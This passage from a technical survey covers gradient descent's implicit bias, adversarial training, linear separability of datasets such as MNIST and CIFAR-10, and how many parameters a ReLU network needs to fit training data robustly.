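Fan and Szepesvári calculate how long each phase lasts when the step size decreases as 1/t^a, with a between 1/3 and 1. The updates become gradient-like after a number of steps of order (log(1/κ))^(1/(1−a)). For a = ½ and κ = 10⁻⁸, this is about 340 times a constant that depends on the data and the settings. At that point the classifier is still nearly optimal for ℓ1 perturbations, because w already has a large norm and new steps barely change its direction. The number of steps needed to reach a fixed Euclidean margin larger than that of every ℓ1-optimal classifier grows as a power of 1/κ. When a = 1, the number of steps before the updates become gradient-like is polynomial in 1/κ, and the number needed to reach the larger margin is exponential.

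The theorems hold for full-batch training and sufficiently small κ. Under those conditions, the limit theorem for positive κ guarantees ℓ2 robustness, but a run of realistic length may stop at a classifier whose robustness is closer to ℓ1 robustness. On the two-point set, training may reach a direction near (1, 1) long before it gets close to (2, 1).

### Convolution and weight penalties

The architecture can change the limit even when the network can still compute the same functions. Faghri and colleagues consider linear networks that apply a circular convolution followed by an ordinary linear layer. The convolution slides a filter as long as the input around the input, wrapping at the ends. Such a network still computes w·x, but gradient descent acts on the filter and the final layer separately, and w is a product of the two.

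Their Corollary 2 uses a separate theorem by Gunasekar and co-authors about the Fourier coefficients of w, which describe w as a sum of waves of different frequencies. For almost all separable data sets, and under conditions on the step size and on convergence, gradient descent on the two-layer network minimises the sum of these coefficients' absolute values, subject to every training point having a correct score of at least 1. By duality, the limit is maximally robust to perturbations whose largest Fourier coefficient is bounded. On the two-point set this classifier is (1, 1), whereas gradient descent applied directly to w gives (2, 1). For networks with more than two layers, the theorem guarantees only convergence to a stationary point of a different, non-convex problem.

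The Fourier bound can protect well against one kind of perturbation and barely at all against another. For example, an image might have 1,024 pixels and a limit of ε on each Fourier coefficient of the perturbation. Changing one pixel by s gives every frequency a coefficient of size s/32, so the limit allows s up to 32ε. Brightening every pixel by s gives a single nonzero coefficient of size 32s, so the limit allows s only up to ε/32.

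A third route adds an explicit penalty λ‖w‖ to the average loss. For λ > 0 the weights remain finite. Faghri and colleagues use a theorem by Rosset and co-authors to show that, as λ tends to zero, the solutions converge in direction to a classifier that is maximally robust in the dual norm (Corollary 3). The result again assumes separable data, and λ may need to be very small. On the nine-to-one set with an ℓ2 penalty, a radius of 0.9 requires λ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, and a radius of 0.95 requires about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

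Faghri and colleagues tested these predictions on the synthetic data from the previous section, with d = 100. They varied d/n from 1 to 32, which reduced the training set from 100 points to about 3. They ran each method for 10,000 steps with three random seeds and compared the results with those of a convex solver. For each perturbation norm, the predicted optimiser and the predicted penalty came closest to the best radius, and the differences between methods grew with d/n. For ℓ2 perturbations, they name coordinate descent as the successful optimiser, apparently a slip for gradient descent, which Corollary 1 predicts.

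Small gaps from the solver's results remained, which Faghri and colleagues attribute to slow convergence of coordinate descent and the convolutional network, and to numerical errors at very small λ. The experiments support the corollaries but do not test the separability assumption, because a linear rule generated all the labels.

### When no hyperplane separates the data

Without separability the argument fails at its first step, because no w* has a negative product with the gradient everywhere. The loss can then have a finite minimiser. The earlier points on the real line are an example, with five + points at 2, four − points at −2 and a stray + point at −4. The exponential loss of the classifier wx is proportional to 9exp(−2w) + exp(4w), which is smallest at w ≈ 0.25, and gradient descent with small steps converges there. On the four XOR points the loss is smallest at w = 0 and b = 0,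 so training converges to a classifier that outputs 0 for every input.

When the weights stay finite, points far from the boundary keep a fixed share of the gradient, so the direction of the weights depends on the whole training set rather than only on the points nearest the boundary.

When only part of the data is separable, only part of w diverges. *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2019) summarises a result by Ji and Telgarsky that divides the space of weights into two complementary parts. In one part, the loss is strongly convex and the weights converge to finite values. In the other, the data are separable and the implicit bias appears. For example, let (3, 0) be labelled + and (−3, 0) labelled −, and let (0, 1) occur once with each label. Without an offset, w₁ grows without bound and w₂ tends to zero. The direction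 of w converges to (1, 0), the maximum-margin direction for the first two points, but the decision boundary passes through (0, 1). Unbounded weights and a convergent direction therefore do not guarantee that a classifier has a robust radius.

### Adversarial training needs more than separability

For a linear classifier, adversarial training at radius ε replaces each loss with exp(−y_i w·x_i + ε‖w‖_*). Li and colleagues show that the result depends on whether ε is below or above the maximum margin γ, measured in the perturbation norm. If ε < γ, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite w attains zero, as in ordinary training. If ε > γ, the loss has a unique, finite minimiser. The condition ε < γ means that a linear classifier without an offset can robustly separate the data at radius ε, which is a stronger requirement than linear separability.

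When the condition holds, adversarial training can be much faster than ordinary gradient descent. Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) prove in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that, for ℓ2 perturbations, adversarial gradient descent reaches a margin of ε in a number of steps polynomial in 1/(γ − ε). Ordinary gradient descent can need exponentially many steps. The extra term ε‖w‖ cancels much of each score, so the loss stays high and the weights keep growing quickly. On the nine-to-one set, where γ = 1, training at ε = 0.9 reaches a radius of 0.9 in a few hundred steps and 0.95 in a little over a thousand.

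This speed depends on the gradient steps, because fitting every original and adversarial example does not by itself produce a large margin quickly. Charles and colleagues also analyse a procedure that adds new adversarial examples in every round and then picks any classifier that fits all the examples so far. In the worst case, the number of rounds needed to reach a given margin grows exponentially with the dimension, even when the training set is just two opposite points.

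Li and colleagues prove a similar speed-up over ordinary gradient descent for ℓ2 perturbations, measured by the direction of w instead of the margin. After T steps, one minus the cosine between w and the best direction is of order 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors. This requires setting ε just below γ, with a gap that shrinks as T grows, but γ is unknown in advance, and finding the maximally robust classifier was supposed to determine it. Setting ε above γ can reduce the classifier's radius. On the nine-to-one set, training at ε = 1.1 gives a classifier that still separates the points but has a radius of 0.49 instead of 1. From about ε = 1.28, the minimiser is w = 0.

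With ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε, adversarial gradient descent has a different limit from ordinary gradient descent. Li and colleagues show that it converges to the classifier with the largest ℓ2 margin after the worst such perturbation. This classifier has an ℓ∞ radius of at least ε, but is guaranteed to approach the best ℓ∞ radius, γ, only as ε approaches γ.

*Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) gives a small example in which the limit is easy to compute. Both points, (½, ¼) and (½, ½), have the label +, and the classifier has no offset, because with one a constant classifier would be right everywhere. For positive weights, the worst perturbation subtracts ε from both coordinates. The point nearest the origin becomes (½ − ε, ¼ − ε), and for ε up to ¼ this vector gives the limiting direction.

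| Training radius ε | Limiting direction | ℓ∞ radius of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1) | about 0.42 |
| 1/8 | (3, 1) | about 0.44 |
| 1/4 | (1, 0) | 0.5 |

The best possible ℓ∞ radius is 0.5, so training at ε = ¼ happens to find it, but in general training at a radius well below γ may not be enough.

Feng and Paudice prove that w approaches its limiting direction at a rate of ln ln t/ln t for any constant step size. Li and colleagues had proved a slower rate, 1/√(ln t), and only for step sizes exponentially small in the dimension. The example at ε = ¼ shows that the new rate cannot be improved in general. The two perturbed points are (¼, 0) and (¼, ¼), so only the second affects w₂. For large t, w₁ grows as 4 ln t and w₂ as 4 ln ln t. The ratio w₂/w₁, which measures the error in direction, is still about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion.

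There is also no uniform guarantee on the loss. For any ε > 0 and any number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a robustly separable data set on which the adversarial loss is still above a fixed positive constant after T steps and increases infinitely often.

All of these results require the data to be robustly separable. If the training radius in the two-point example rises to ½, the square of allowed perturbations around (½, ¼) runs from 0 to 1 in the first coordinate and from −¼ to ¾ in the second. This square contains the origin, where every linear classifier without an offset has a score of zero, so no w gives the correct sign throughout the square. Above ½, the only minimiser of the adversarial loss is w = 0. The two training points are still linearly separable at these radii, but they are no longer robustly separable.

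## When data are linearly separable, in input space and in a network's features

Results on maximum-margin training assume linearly separable data. Whether a training set is linearly separable depends on how its labels relate to its inputs, and on the number of points and dimensions. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out the effect of these two numbers by counting linearly separable labellings.

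### Counting labellings

There are 2^n ways to give n points the labels + and −. Cover's theorem gives the number of these labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can produce. As Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) state it in *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, the number for n points in m dimensions is

C(n, m) = 2 × the sum of (n−1 choose k) for k from 0 to m − 1.

The formula requires general position, meaning that any m or fewer of the points are linearly independent. Appending a constant coordinate 1 to every input extends the formula to hyperplanes with an offset, with m = d + 1 for d input dimensions. In the plane, general position then means that no three points lie on a line. For four such points the count is C(4, 3) = 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14, so a line can produce 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, the two missing labellings give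 opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels, as in the XOR example. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, the missing labellings give the inner point one label and the other three points the other.

We can derive this number by adding the points one at a time. Three points that are not on a line allow all eight labellings, and each extends to at least one labelling of four points. A labelling extends to two exactly when some line through the fourth point produces it, because shifting that line slightly can put the fourth point on either side. Lines through a fixed point have one fewer degree of freedom, so they produce only C(3, 2) = 6 of the eight labellings, and the total is 8 + 6 = 14. The same argument gives C(n + 1, m) = C(n, m) + C(n, m − 1) in general.

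Fewer labellings are linearly separable when the points are not in general position. If three of the four points lie on a line, no linear classifier can give the middle one a different label from both of its neighbours, whatever the label of the fourth point. This rules out four labellings and leaves 12. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) proves bounds for such cases. Let r be the dimension of the space that the extended points span, and s the largest number such that every s of them are linearly independent. If 0 < s < r, the number of separable labellings lies strictly between C(n, s) and C(n, r), which are 8 and 14 in this example.

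### Two points per dimension, and more

Dividing C(n, m) by 2^n gives the probability that a random labelling is separable. This equals the probability of at most m − 1 heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For n = 2m the condition is fewer heads than tails in an odd number of tosses, so the probability is exactly one half. In high dimensions the probability drops abruptly as n passes this threshold, because the number of heads is rarely far from half the tosses. For images with 784 pixels and a classifier with an offset, m = 785 and the threshold is 1,570 points. If the points are in general position, a random labelling of 1,400 points is not separable about three times in a million, and a random labelling of 1,800 points is separable about three times in a hundred million.

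The number of coordinates can overstate the relevant dimension. A pixel that is black in every image adds a coordinate but does not help separate the images. Häberle and Bölcskei argue that general position usually fails for real data, which tend to concentrate on low-dimensional sets. They divide such a set into components and show that the threshold is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any component spans.

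Data with real labels can be linearly separable far beyond the threshold, because real labels depend on the inputs, while Cover's count weights all labellings equally. If a linear rule generates the labels, the data are separable however many points there are. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi analyse a case between random labels and labels generated by a linear rule. Their inputs come from two normal distributions, one for each class, with means μ and −μ and unit variance in every direction, and the number of points n grows in proportion to the dimension d. The distributions overlap, so every linear classifier misclassifies some new inputs. If the length V of μ is 2, the best linear classifier misclassifies 2.3% of them. Yet their formula implies that training sets remain linearly separable up to about 21 points per dimension. At 20 points per dimension, the best classifier for new inputs misclassifies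 almost one training point for every two dimensions, but some other hyperplane classifies all the training points correctly.

They also derive the threshold for (ε, q)-separability, their term for robust separability at radius ε by linear classifiers without an offset, where q denotes the dual norm. As n and d grow, its probability tends to 1 if n/d is below a threshold and to 0 if it is above. For ℓ2 perturbations the threshold is 1 divided by

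the minimum over θ of E[max{0, ε√(1+θ²) − θV + g√(1+θ²)}²],

where g is a standard normal variable and θ is the ratio between the part of w along μ and the part at right angles to it. Evaluating the formula gives the following numbers of points per dimension.

| ℓ2 perturbation size ε | Threshold as V tends to 0 | Threshold for V = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 2.1 |
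| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.43 |

As V tends to 0, the inputs carry no information about the labels, and the formula gives Cover's two points per dimension at ε = 0. The rest of that column agrees with Elizabeth Gardner's calculation of the capacity for random labels as a function of the margin. For V = 2, a perturbation size of 1 is only half the distance from each mean to the ideal boundary, but it lowers the threshold by a factor of ten. A training set with ten points per dimension is almost certainly linearly separable in this model but almost certainly not robustly separable at radius 0.5. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi remark that one expects a longer μ to lower the threshold, but at a fixed ε their formula shows that it raises the threshold.

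### Tests on real training sets

Linear programming can determine whether a training set is linearly separable. A solver searches for any w and b that satisfy the constraints of the norm problem, without minimising the norm. If none exist, it can prove this by finding a point that lies in the convex hulls of both classes.

*On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2026) applies this test to MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digit images, each 28 × 28 pixels. In the training set of 60,000 images, 38 of the 45 pairs of digits are linearly separable. The exceptions are 2–3, 2–8, 3–5, 3–8, 4–9, 5–8 and 7–9. No digit is linearly separable from the other nine together. Zhong and co-authors had earlier ranked the pairs using a different method, and the six pairs they ranked as hardest to separate are all among the seven exceptions.

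Each pair has between 11,000 and 13,000 training images, or about 14 to 17 per pixel. If the labels were random, the probability that a pair of this size would be linearly separable would be below 10^−2,000, so the 38 separable pairs are separable because of how their labels relate to the images.

The same is true of the smaller test set, where the small sample makes separation easier but does not explain it on its own. Hajnal found all 45 pairs separable and attributed this to the small sample, but even the smallest pair, 5–6, has 1,850 images, above the random-label threshold of 1,570. Seven digits are also separable from all the others in the test set, at almost 13 images per pixel.

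Adding the test images to the training images did not change which pairs were linearly separable. Hajnal concludes that training on the training set alone could in theory find a hyperplane that also separates the test set. Such a hyperplane exists for each of the 38 separable pairs, but it need not be the one with the maximum margin on the training set. Hajnal did not compute margins, so the separable pairs could have very small robust radii.

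Evidence for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is less direct. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) describes a linear-programming test for whether two whole datasets are linearly separable. The test separated MNIST from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, but not CIFAR-10 from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. For that pair, the best plane it found misclassified about 18% and 15% of the images. This does not show whether two classes within CIFAR-10 are linearly separable.

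Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, tested two such classes, cats and dogs, for convex separability, a weaker property than linear separability. They call an ordered pair of sets convexly separable if some closed convex set contains all of the second set and none of the first. For finite sets, this means that no point of the first lies in the convex hull of the second, whereas linear separability requires that the two hulls do not meet. The XOR points are convexly separable in both orders but not linearly separable.

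For every cat image, Pfrommer and colleagues computed the closest weighted average of all 5,000 dog images, and they did the reverse for every dog image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the distance from an image to its closest average was always at least 52 in ℓ1, and typically about 295 in ℓ1 and 6.65 in ℓ2. The two classes are therefore convexly separable in both orders, but the test does not show whether they are linearly separable.

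Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that high dimension explains the result, and prove that M + N random points are convexly separable with probability at least

1 − (1 − M!N!/(M+N)!)^d.

With 5,000 images of each animal and d = 3,072, this lower bound is less than 10^−3,000. They also prove that separation is certain when d ≥ M + N, which here means at least 10,000 dimensions. The theorem therefore does not explain the finding on CIFAR-10. Because the cat and dog images are convexly separable, some ReLU network whose output is a convex function of the input fits them all. But the network of this kind that they trained classified only 73.4% of the training images correctly, and they pose reaching perfect training accuracy as an open problem.

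None of these tests covers text or tabular data, where separability depends heavily on how the data are represented. If each document is a list of word counts and the vocabulary has more words than the collection has documents, the lists may well be linearly independent. If they are, every labelling is separable, even a random one, so a positive test gives no information about the labels. By contrast, a table with 20 numerical columns and 10,000 rows has a random-label threshold of only 42 rows, so it can be separable only if the labels follow a linear rule very closely.

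### Separating the data with a hidden layer

A hidden layer replaces each input x with a list of features F(x), and a hyperplane in the space of features corresponds to a curved boundary in input space. Cover's theorem also applies to the features, so if m features put almost every training set in general position, the threshold rises to 2m points, however few coordinates the inputs have. In their work on scattering networks, Häberle and Bölcskei show that the features put almost every training set in general position exactly when they map no region of positive volume into a subspace of fewer than m dimensions.

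ReLU layers with more than d + 1 units do not meet this condition. Each unit switches on or off at a hyperplane in input space, and in each region between these hyperplanes the layer is a linear function plus a constant. The features of any one region therefore span at most d + 1 dimensions. If the entire training set falls into one region, the hidden layer, however wide, cannot separate any labelling that was not already separable in input space. The layer can help only if switching hyperplanes pass between the training points.

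Random weights and offsets can achieve this without any training. Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, consider n points within distance R of the origin. Each unit has a random weight vector of length 1 and an offset drawn uniformly between −R and R, so its hyperplane can cut the ball of radius R anywhere. With h the half-distance in ℓ2, they prove that the features are linearly separable with probability at least 1 − η if

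width ≥ 8(d − 1) · (2R²/h²)^d · ln(n/η).

For each training point x_i, the proof needs a unit that is active at x_i and inactive at every oppositely labelled point no farther from the origin. A random unit has some chance of cutting off just a small cap of the ball around x_i, so with enough units, a suitable one is likely to exist for every point. One can then choose the output weights in turn, starting with the point nearest the origin. Each new weight must outweigh the earlier units' combined contribution at its own point. It does not affect the oppositely labelled points already handled, because its unit is inactive there.

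Since every weight may have to be many times larger than the ones before it, the guaranteed margin in the space of features shrinks exponentially with the number of points. It is slightly more than

(2R/√n) · (1 + 4dR²/h²)^(−n).

For example, the four XOR points with a third coordinate of zero have n = 4, d = 3, R² = 2 and h = 1. For a failure probability of 1%, the theorem requires 6,136 units and guarantees a margin of about 3.8 × 10^−6. For data with 784 dimensions, the required width exceeds 10^239 even in the most favourable case, h = R.

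A second theorem by Ghosal and colleagues replaces d with a measure of the data's geometric complexity. For finite training sets, the width then grows only as a power of n, with an exponent that depends on R/h and an unspecified constant, but the guaranteed margin is still exponentially small in n.

Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021) obtain a better margin in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks* by using two random ReLU layers. For n inputs in a ball of radius 1, the first layer's width need only grow with the logarithm of n. The second layer's width grows as a power of n, and the guaranteed margin falls as a power of n instead of exponentially. These powers can be enormous because the exponent contains the factor (2h)^−8, which grows 256-fold when the distance between the classes is halved. Dirksen and colleagues expect this dependence can be improved, because other constructions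 fit n points with roughly n neurons.

### From a feature margin to an input radius

If the features are linearly separable and stay fixed, the theorems on linear classifiers apply to the final layer. But these theorems guarantee maximal robustness only to perturbations of the features, whereas an adversary perturbs the input.

A margin in feature space guarantees robustness in input space if F is L-Lipschitz, meaning that ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖ for all x and δ. Suppose the final layer computes a·F(x) + c with ‖a‖₂ = 1 and classifies every training point correctly with a margin of at least γ. A perturbation δ changes the score by at most L‖δ‖, so no training prediction changes if ‖δ‖ < γ/L. Multiplying all the features and c by 100 multiplies both γ and L by 100 and leaves γ/L unchanged, so a large γ alone does not guarantee robustness.

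An example on the real line shows how much robustness the conversion can lose. Let the + point be 1 and the − point be −1, so that h = 1, and take the two features

x and F₂(x) = σ(1000x − 998) − σ(1000x − 1000).

The second feature is 0 up to x = 0.998, rises steeply to 2 at x = 1 and stays there. In feature space the two training points are (1, 2) and (−1, 0), and the maximum-margin hyperplane is x + F₂ = 1, with a margin of √2 ≈ 1.41. Since L is about 1,000, the guaranteed input radius is about 0.0014. The true radius is only about 0.002, because the prediction for the + point changes at x ≈ 0.998. A classifier that uses only the first feature has a smaller feature margin, 1, but its input radius is also 1, the largest possible, so maximising the feature margin reduces the true input radius by 99.8% in this example.

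For the random features of Ghosal and colleagues, L is at most the square root of the width, because each unit's weight vector has length 1. In the four-point example this bound is about 78, so the margin of 3.8 × 10^−6 guarantees an input radius of about 5 × 10^−8. A ReLU network with four hidden units attains the half-distance, which is 1. These random features may be far more robust than this worst-case calculation suggests, but the theorem of Ghosal and colleagues does not guarantee it.

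The usual bound on L for a deep network is the product of its layers' bounds. If each of ten layers stretches distances by at most a factor of 3, then L ≤ 59,049, and a feature margin of 10 guarantees a radius of only 0.00017. The true constant can be much smaller than the product, but Pfrommer and colleagues note that ordinary networks tend to have large Lipschitz constants and therefore weak guarantees.

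Whether an image is closer to the decision boundaries or to the convex hull of the training set can also depend on the space. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) compares these distances for CIFAR-10 images. In pixel space, the boundaries are usually very close to an image, while the hull is rather far away. In the network's feature space, the hull is closer than the boundaries.

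The conversion is useful when the network's design keeps L small. Pfrommer and colleagues use the features x − μ and |x − μ|, where μ is now the mean of the training images. For this map, L is at most 2 in ℓ1, √2 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞. A convex network g then computes the score from these features, and a positive score indicates the class that needs protection, such as malware. A convex function never falls below its tangent planes, so a perturbation δ lowers the score by at most L‖∇g‖_* ‖δ‖, with the gradient taken at the features of the unperturbed input. A positive prediction therefore holds for every perturbation smaller than the score divided by L‖∇g‖_*. The guarantee covers only the protected class, because the tangent plane does not limit how far a perturbation can raise a negative score.

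## How a large network fits any consistent training set, and what a robust fit costs

The results on random features are for networks with fixed hidden layers, where we solve only for the output weights. If we can choose the hidden weights too, we need far fewer units to fit any training set in which no input occurs with two different labels. Faghri and colleagues rely on this ability to fit the training set when they drop the separability assumption for deep learning. It guarantees that some network in the class has a positive robust radius. But the radius of a network that fits can lie anywhere between zero and the half-distance h, and getting close to h can take a much larger network than fitting alone.

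### Fitting any labels along one line

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, prove that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can take any prescribed values at any n distinct points in d dimensions. The network computes

c(x) = w₁σ(a·x − b₁) + … + w_nσ(a·x − b_n).

The network's hidden units all project the input onto the same direction a and differ only in their thresholds b_j. The proof chooses the direction first, then the thresholds, then the output weights.

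The projections z_i = a·x_i of the n points must all be different. Two distinct points share a projection only if the direction a is perpendicular to their difference, and almost every direction avoids this for all pairs. We can then number the points so that z₁ < z₂ < … < z_n.

The thresholds alternate with the projections, with b₁ < z₁ < b₂ < z₂ and so on. Unit j is then inactive at the first j − 1 points and active at the rest.

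The equations c(x_i) = y_i now form a triangular system. The first contains only w₁, the second only w₁ and w₂, and each further equation adds one unknown, whose coefficient z_i − b_i is positive. So we can solve them in order, whatever the labels are.

For example, let the inputs be the numbers 1, 2 and 3, with the labels +1, −1 and +1, and let the thresholds be 0, 1 and 2. (A threshold may coincide with the previous point, because the unit is still inactive there.) The equations are

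w₁ = 1, 2w₁ + w₂ = −1, 3w₁ + 2w₂ + w₃ = 1,

and the solution is w = (1, −3, 4). The network σ(z) − 3σ(z − 1) + 4σ(z − 2) therefore fits all three labels exactly.

With one hidden layer, this construction needs one unit for each of the n training points. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version with k layers of about n/k units each, whose number of weights is still proportional to n + d.

### The random-label experiments

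Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can find such a fit, since the construction proves only that one exists. They replaced every label on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained several standard architectures with the settings they had used for the true labels. The networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, while the theorem requires only 102,352 for images cropped to 2,352 numbers each.

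A small version of the Inception architecture and a fully connected network with three hidden layers fitted all the random labels. A small AlexNet fitted 99.82% of them, missing 90 images, and a network with a single hidden layer of 512 units fitted 99.34%, missing 330. All four networks did about as well as guessing on test images. Training on the random labels took longer than training on the true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

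The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and began to converge on them sooner than on real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images may be easier to fit because they lie farther apart than natural images of the same category.

On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, the larger Inception V3 network fitted 95.2% of the random labels and failed to fit about 61,000. Zhang and colleagues thought that tuning the training settings would probably close the gap, but did not try it. Even with the true labels and no regularisation, this network misclassified about 6,000 training images, so the trained classifier did not meet the constraints in the definition of maximal robustness.

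A training accuracy of 100% proves that the architecture can fit that particular labelling, but a lower accuracy does not prove that it can't, because training may have missed weights that would fit. For example, AlexNet failed to converge on random labels when Zhang and colleagues added their default penalty on large weights, although the penalty does not change which functions the architecture can compute. The experiments did not measure robust radii, so they leave open whether training tends to find robust fits.

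### How few parameters are enough

Fitting arbitrary real values at the n training points takes at least n parameters, and 2n + d are enough. A classifier needs far fewer parameters because it only has to produce labels from a finite list.

The lower limit on the number of parameters comes from the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of networks can label in every possible way. For ReLU networks with P parameters, the VC dimension is at most of order P², so a class that can fit every labelling of n points needs at least on the order of √n parameters. Kim and colleagues report that Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir matched this limit in 2021, up to logarithmic factors, with a construction that works for any n distinct inputs. The weights on the d input coordinates add d more parameters. For CIFAR-10, √n is about 224 and d is 3,072, so the input weights account for most of the total.

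Fitting n labels with only √n weights requires very precise weights. A list of n random binary labels contains n bits of information, so each weight has to store about √n bits. For 50,000 labels that is about 224 bits per weight, while common number formats have 32 or fewer. The √n count shows what an architecture can represent with exact arithmetic, and networks used in practice are much larger.

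### Equal fits with unequal radii

In the three-point example, the closest points with different labels are 1 apart, so h = ½. The network σ(z) − 3σ(z − 1) + 4σ(z − 2) changes sign at 1.5 and 2.5, halfway between neighbouring points, so its robust radius is ½, the largest possible.

Moving the second threshold from 1 to 1.9 and solving the equations again gives

σ(z) − 30σ(z − 1.9) + 31σ(z − 2).

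This network also returns exactly +1, −1 and +1. But its output keeps rising until z = 1.9, then drops steeply and crosses zero at 57/29 ≈ 1.966, so its robust radius is only 1/29, or about 0.034. In general, a second threshold at 2 − g gives a radius of g/(3 − g), which approaches zero as g does. A loss that depends only on the outputs at the training points has the same value for all these networks, however robust they are.

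The robust radius can shrink quickly as points are added. Suppose the inputs are 1, 2, 3, … with alternating labels, and every threshold is 0.1 below its point. Each unit then has to cancel the steep slope left by the previous one, so the slopes grow roughly ninefold per point. At the tenth point the slope is about 5 billion, and the robust radius is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. If each threshold is instead at the previous point, the radius stays at ½ for any number of points.

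Zhang and colleagues remark that the smallest eigenvalue of the triangular matrix, which equals the smallest gap z_i − b_i, can give reasonable bounds on the weights. In the alternating example, this eigenvalue is 0.1 for any number of points, but the weights grow exponentially with the number of points. When a matrix is not symmetric, its eigenvalues alone do not limit the size of the solution.

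The direction a also limits the radius, even with the best thresholds. For the four XOR points, no network whose hidden units all use the same direction has an ℓ2 radius above 0.71, and the two-unit network from the first section attains this value. Reaching the half-distance, which is 1, requires hidden units with different directions.

The loss can be far greater for images. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, measured a smallest ℓ2 distance of 2.83 between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes, with pixel values between 0 and 1, so h ≈ 1.4. If a has length 1, the projections of the images fit into an interval of length √3072 ≈ 55.4. If only one in ten neighbouring pairs on this line has different labels, the interval contains about 5,000 gaps between differently labelled neighbours, and the smallest is at most 0.011. No choice of thresholds could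 then give a radius above 0.0055, which is about 250 times smaller than h.

### A network that reaches the half-distance

As the first section showed, the nearest-point rule of Yang and colleagues keeps every training label under perturbations smaller than h. For two classes, the rule takes the sign of

f(x) = (distance to the nearest − point − distance to the nearest + point) / 2h.

With more than two classes, Yang and colleagues compute the distance to each class and choose the nearest class.

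A ReLU network can apply the two-class rule exactly. In ℓ2, the squared distance from x to x_i is ‖x‖² − (2x_i·x − ‖x_i‖²). The first term is the same for every training point, so the nearest point is the one with the largest value of 2x_i·x − ‖x_i‖², which is linear in x. The function

φ(x) = max over + points of (2x_i·x − ‖x_i‖²) − max over − points of (2x_i·x − ‖x_i‖²)

is positive exactly when the nearest training point has the label +. ReLU layers can compute a maximum two numbers at a time, because max(u, v) = v + σ(u − v). For the four XOR points, φ is four times the network g from the first section. In ℓ1 and ℓ∞, the distances themselves are piecewise linear, so a ReLU network can compute f directly.

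If we don't limit their size, ReLU networks can therefore attain the upper limit h in all three norms for every training set without contradictory labels. But the network contains a copy of the training set, and its linear functions alone have n(d + 1) coefficients, or about 154 million for CIFAR-10.

### How far apart the classes are in image data

Yang and colleagues measured how much robustness four image data sets allow. They used an exact search to find the ℓ∞ distance from each training image to the closest one with a different label. The smallest of these distances is 2h, so we compare the attack radius ε with half of it, h. The last column below gives the robustness ratio ρ = ε/h, which is the radius a classifier must achieve to withstand attacks of size ε, as a fraction of h.

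| Data set | Usual attack radius ε | Smallest distance 2h | Half-distance h | Ratio ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.29 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.06 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three training examples, among them a duplicated image with two labels. Yang and colleagues list the four attack radii as typical, and ρ is proportional to the radius. On MNIST, a radius of 0.3 would give a ρ of 0.81.

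Yang and colleagues summarise the distances as three to seven times the attack radius. That is true of the first three data sets, but for Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet classes, the distance is 36 times the radius. The attack radius comes closest to h, the theoretical maximum, on SVHN, where a classifier must be robust out to two thirds of h to withstand the usual attack.

Park and colleagues repeated the measurements and found nearly the same ℓ∞ distances as before for MNIST and CIFAR-10, but 0.235 for Restricted ImageNet, which would lower that dataset's ratio to 0.04. Their figures for CIFAR-100 contradict each other. They report a smallest distance of zero in ℓ2 and 0.067 in ℓ∞, but two images at ℓ2 distance zero are identical, so their ℓ∞ distance must also be zero.

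The closest pair of images from different classes determines h, but other pairs of classes can be farther apart. In CIFAR-10, the smallest ℓ2 distance between images from two different classes is 2.83 for the closest two classes and averages 5.06 over all pairs of classes. A classifier for only two classes could therefore reach a robust radius of about 2.5 on average, while a classifier for all ten is limited to 1.4.

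Every ratio in the table is below 1, so there are classifiers that are robust on the training set at these radii. Yang and colleagues also built proof-of-concept networks with high accuracy and robustness on some of the data sets.

### The size of a robust fit

Kim and colleagues ask how many parameters a ReLU network needs for robust memorisation, which means fitting every label throughout a ball of radius ρh around each training point. Only the ratio ρ matters, because rescaling the inputs rescales h by the same factor, and the first layer can undo the rescaling. Their main results concern the ℓ2 norm. For each n, d, ρ and number of classes, they give one architecture that, with suitable weights, works for any data set of that size. The table leaves out constants, logarithmic factors and the d input weights.

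| Robustness ratio ρ | Sufficient number of parameters | Largest perturbation for CIFAR-10 (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5n√d) | √n | 0.0000001 |
| up to 1/(5√d) | n d^(1/4) ρ^(1/2), with a small error | 0.005 |
| up to 1 | n d² ρ⁴ | 1.4 |

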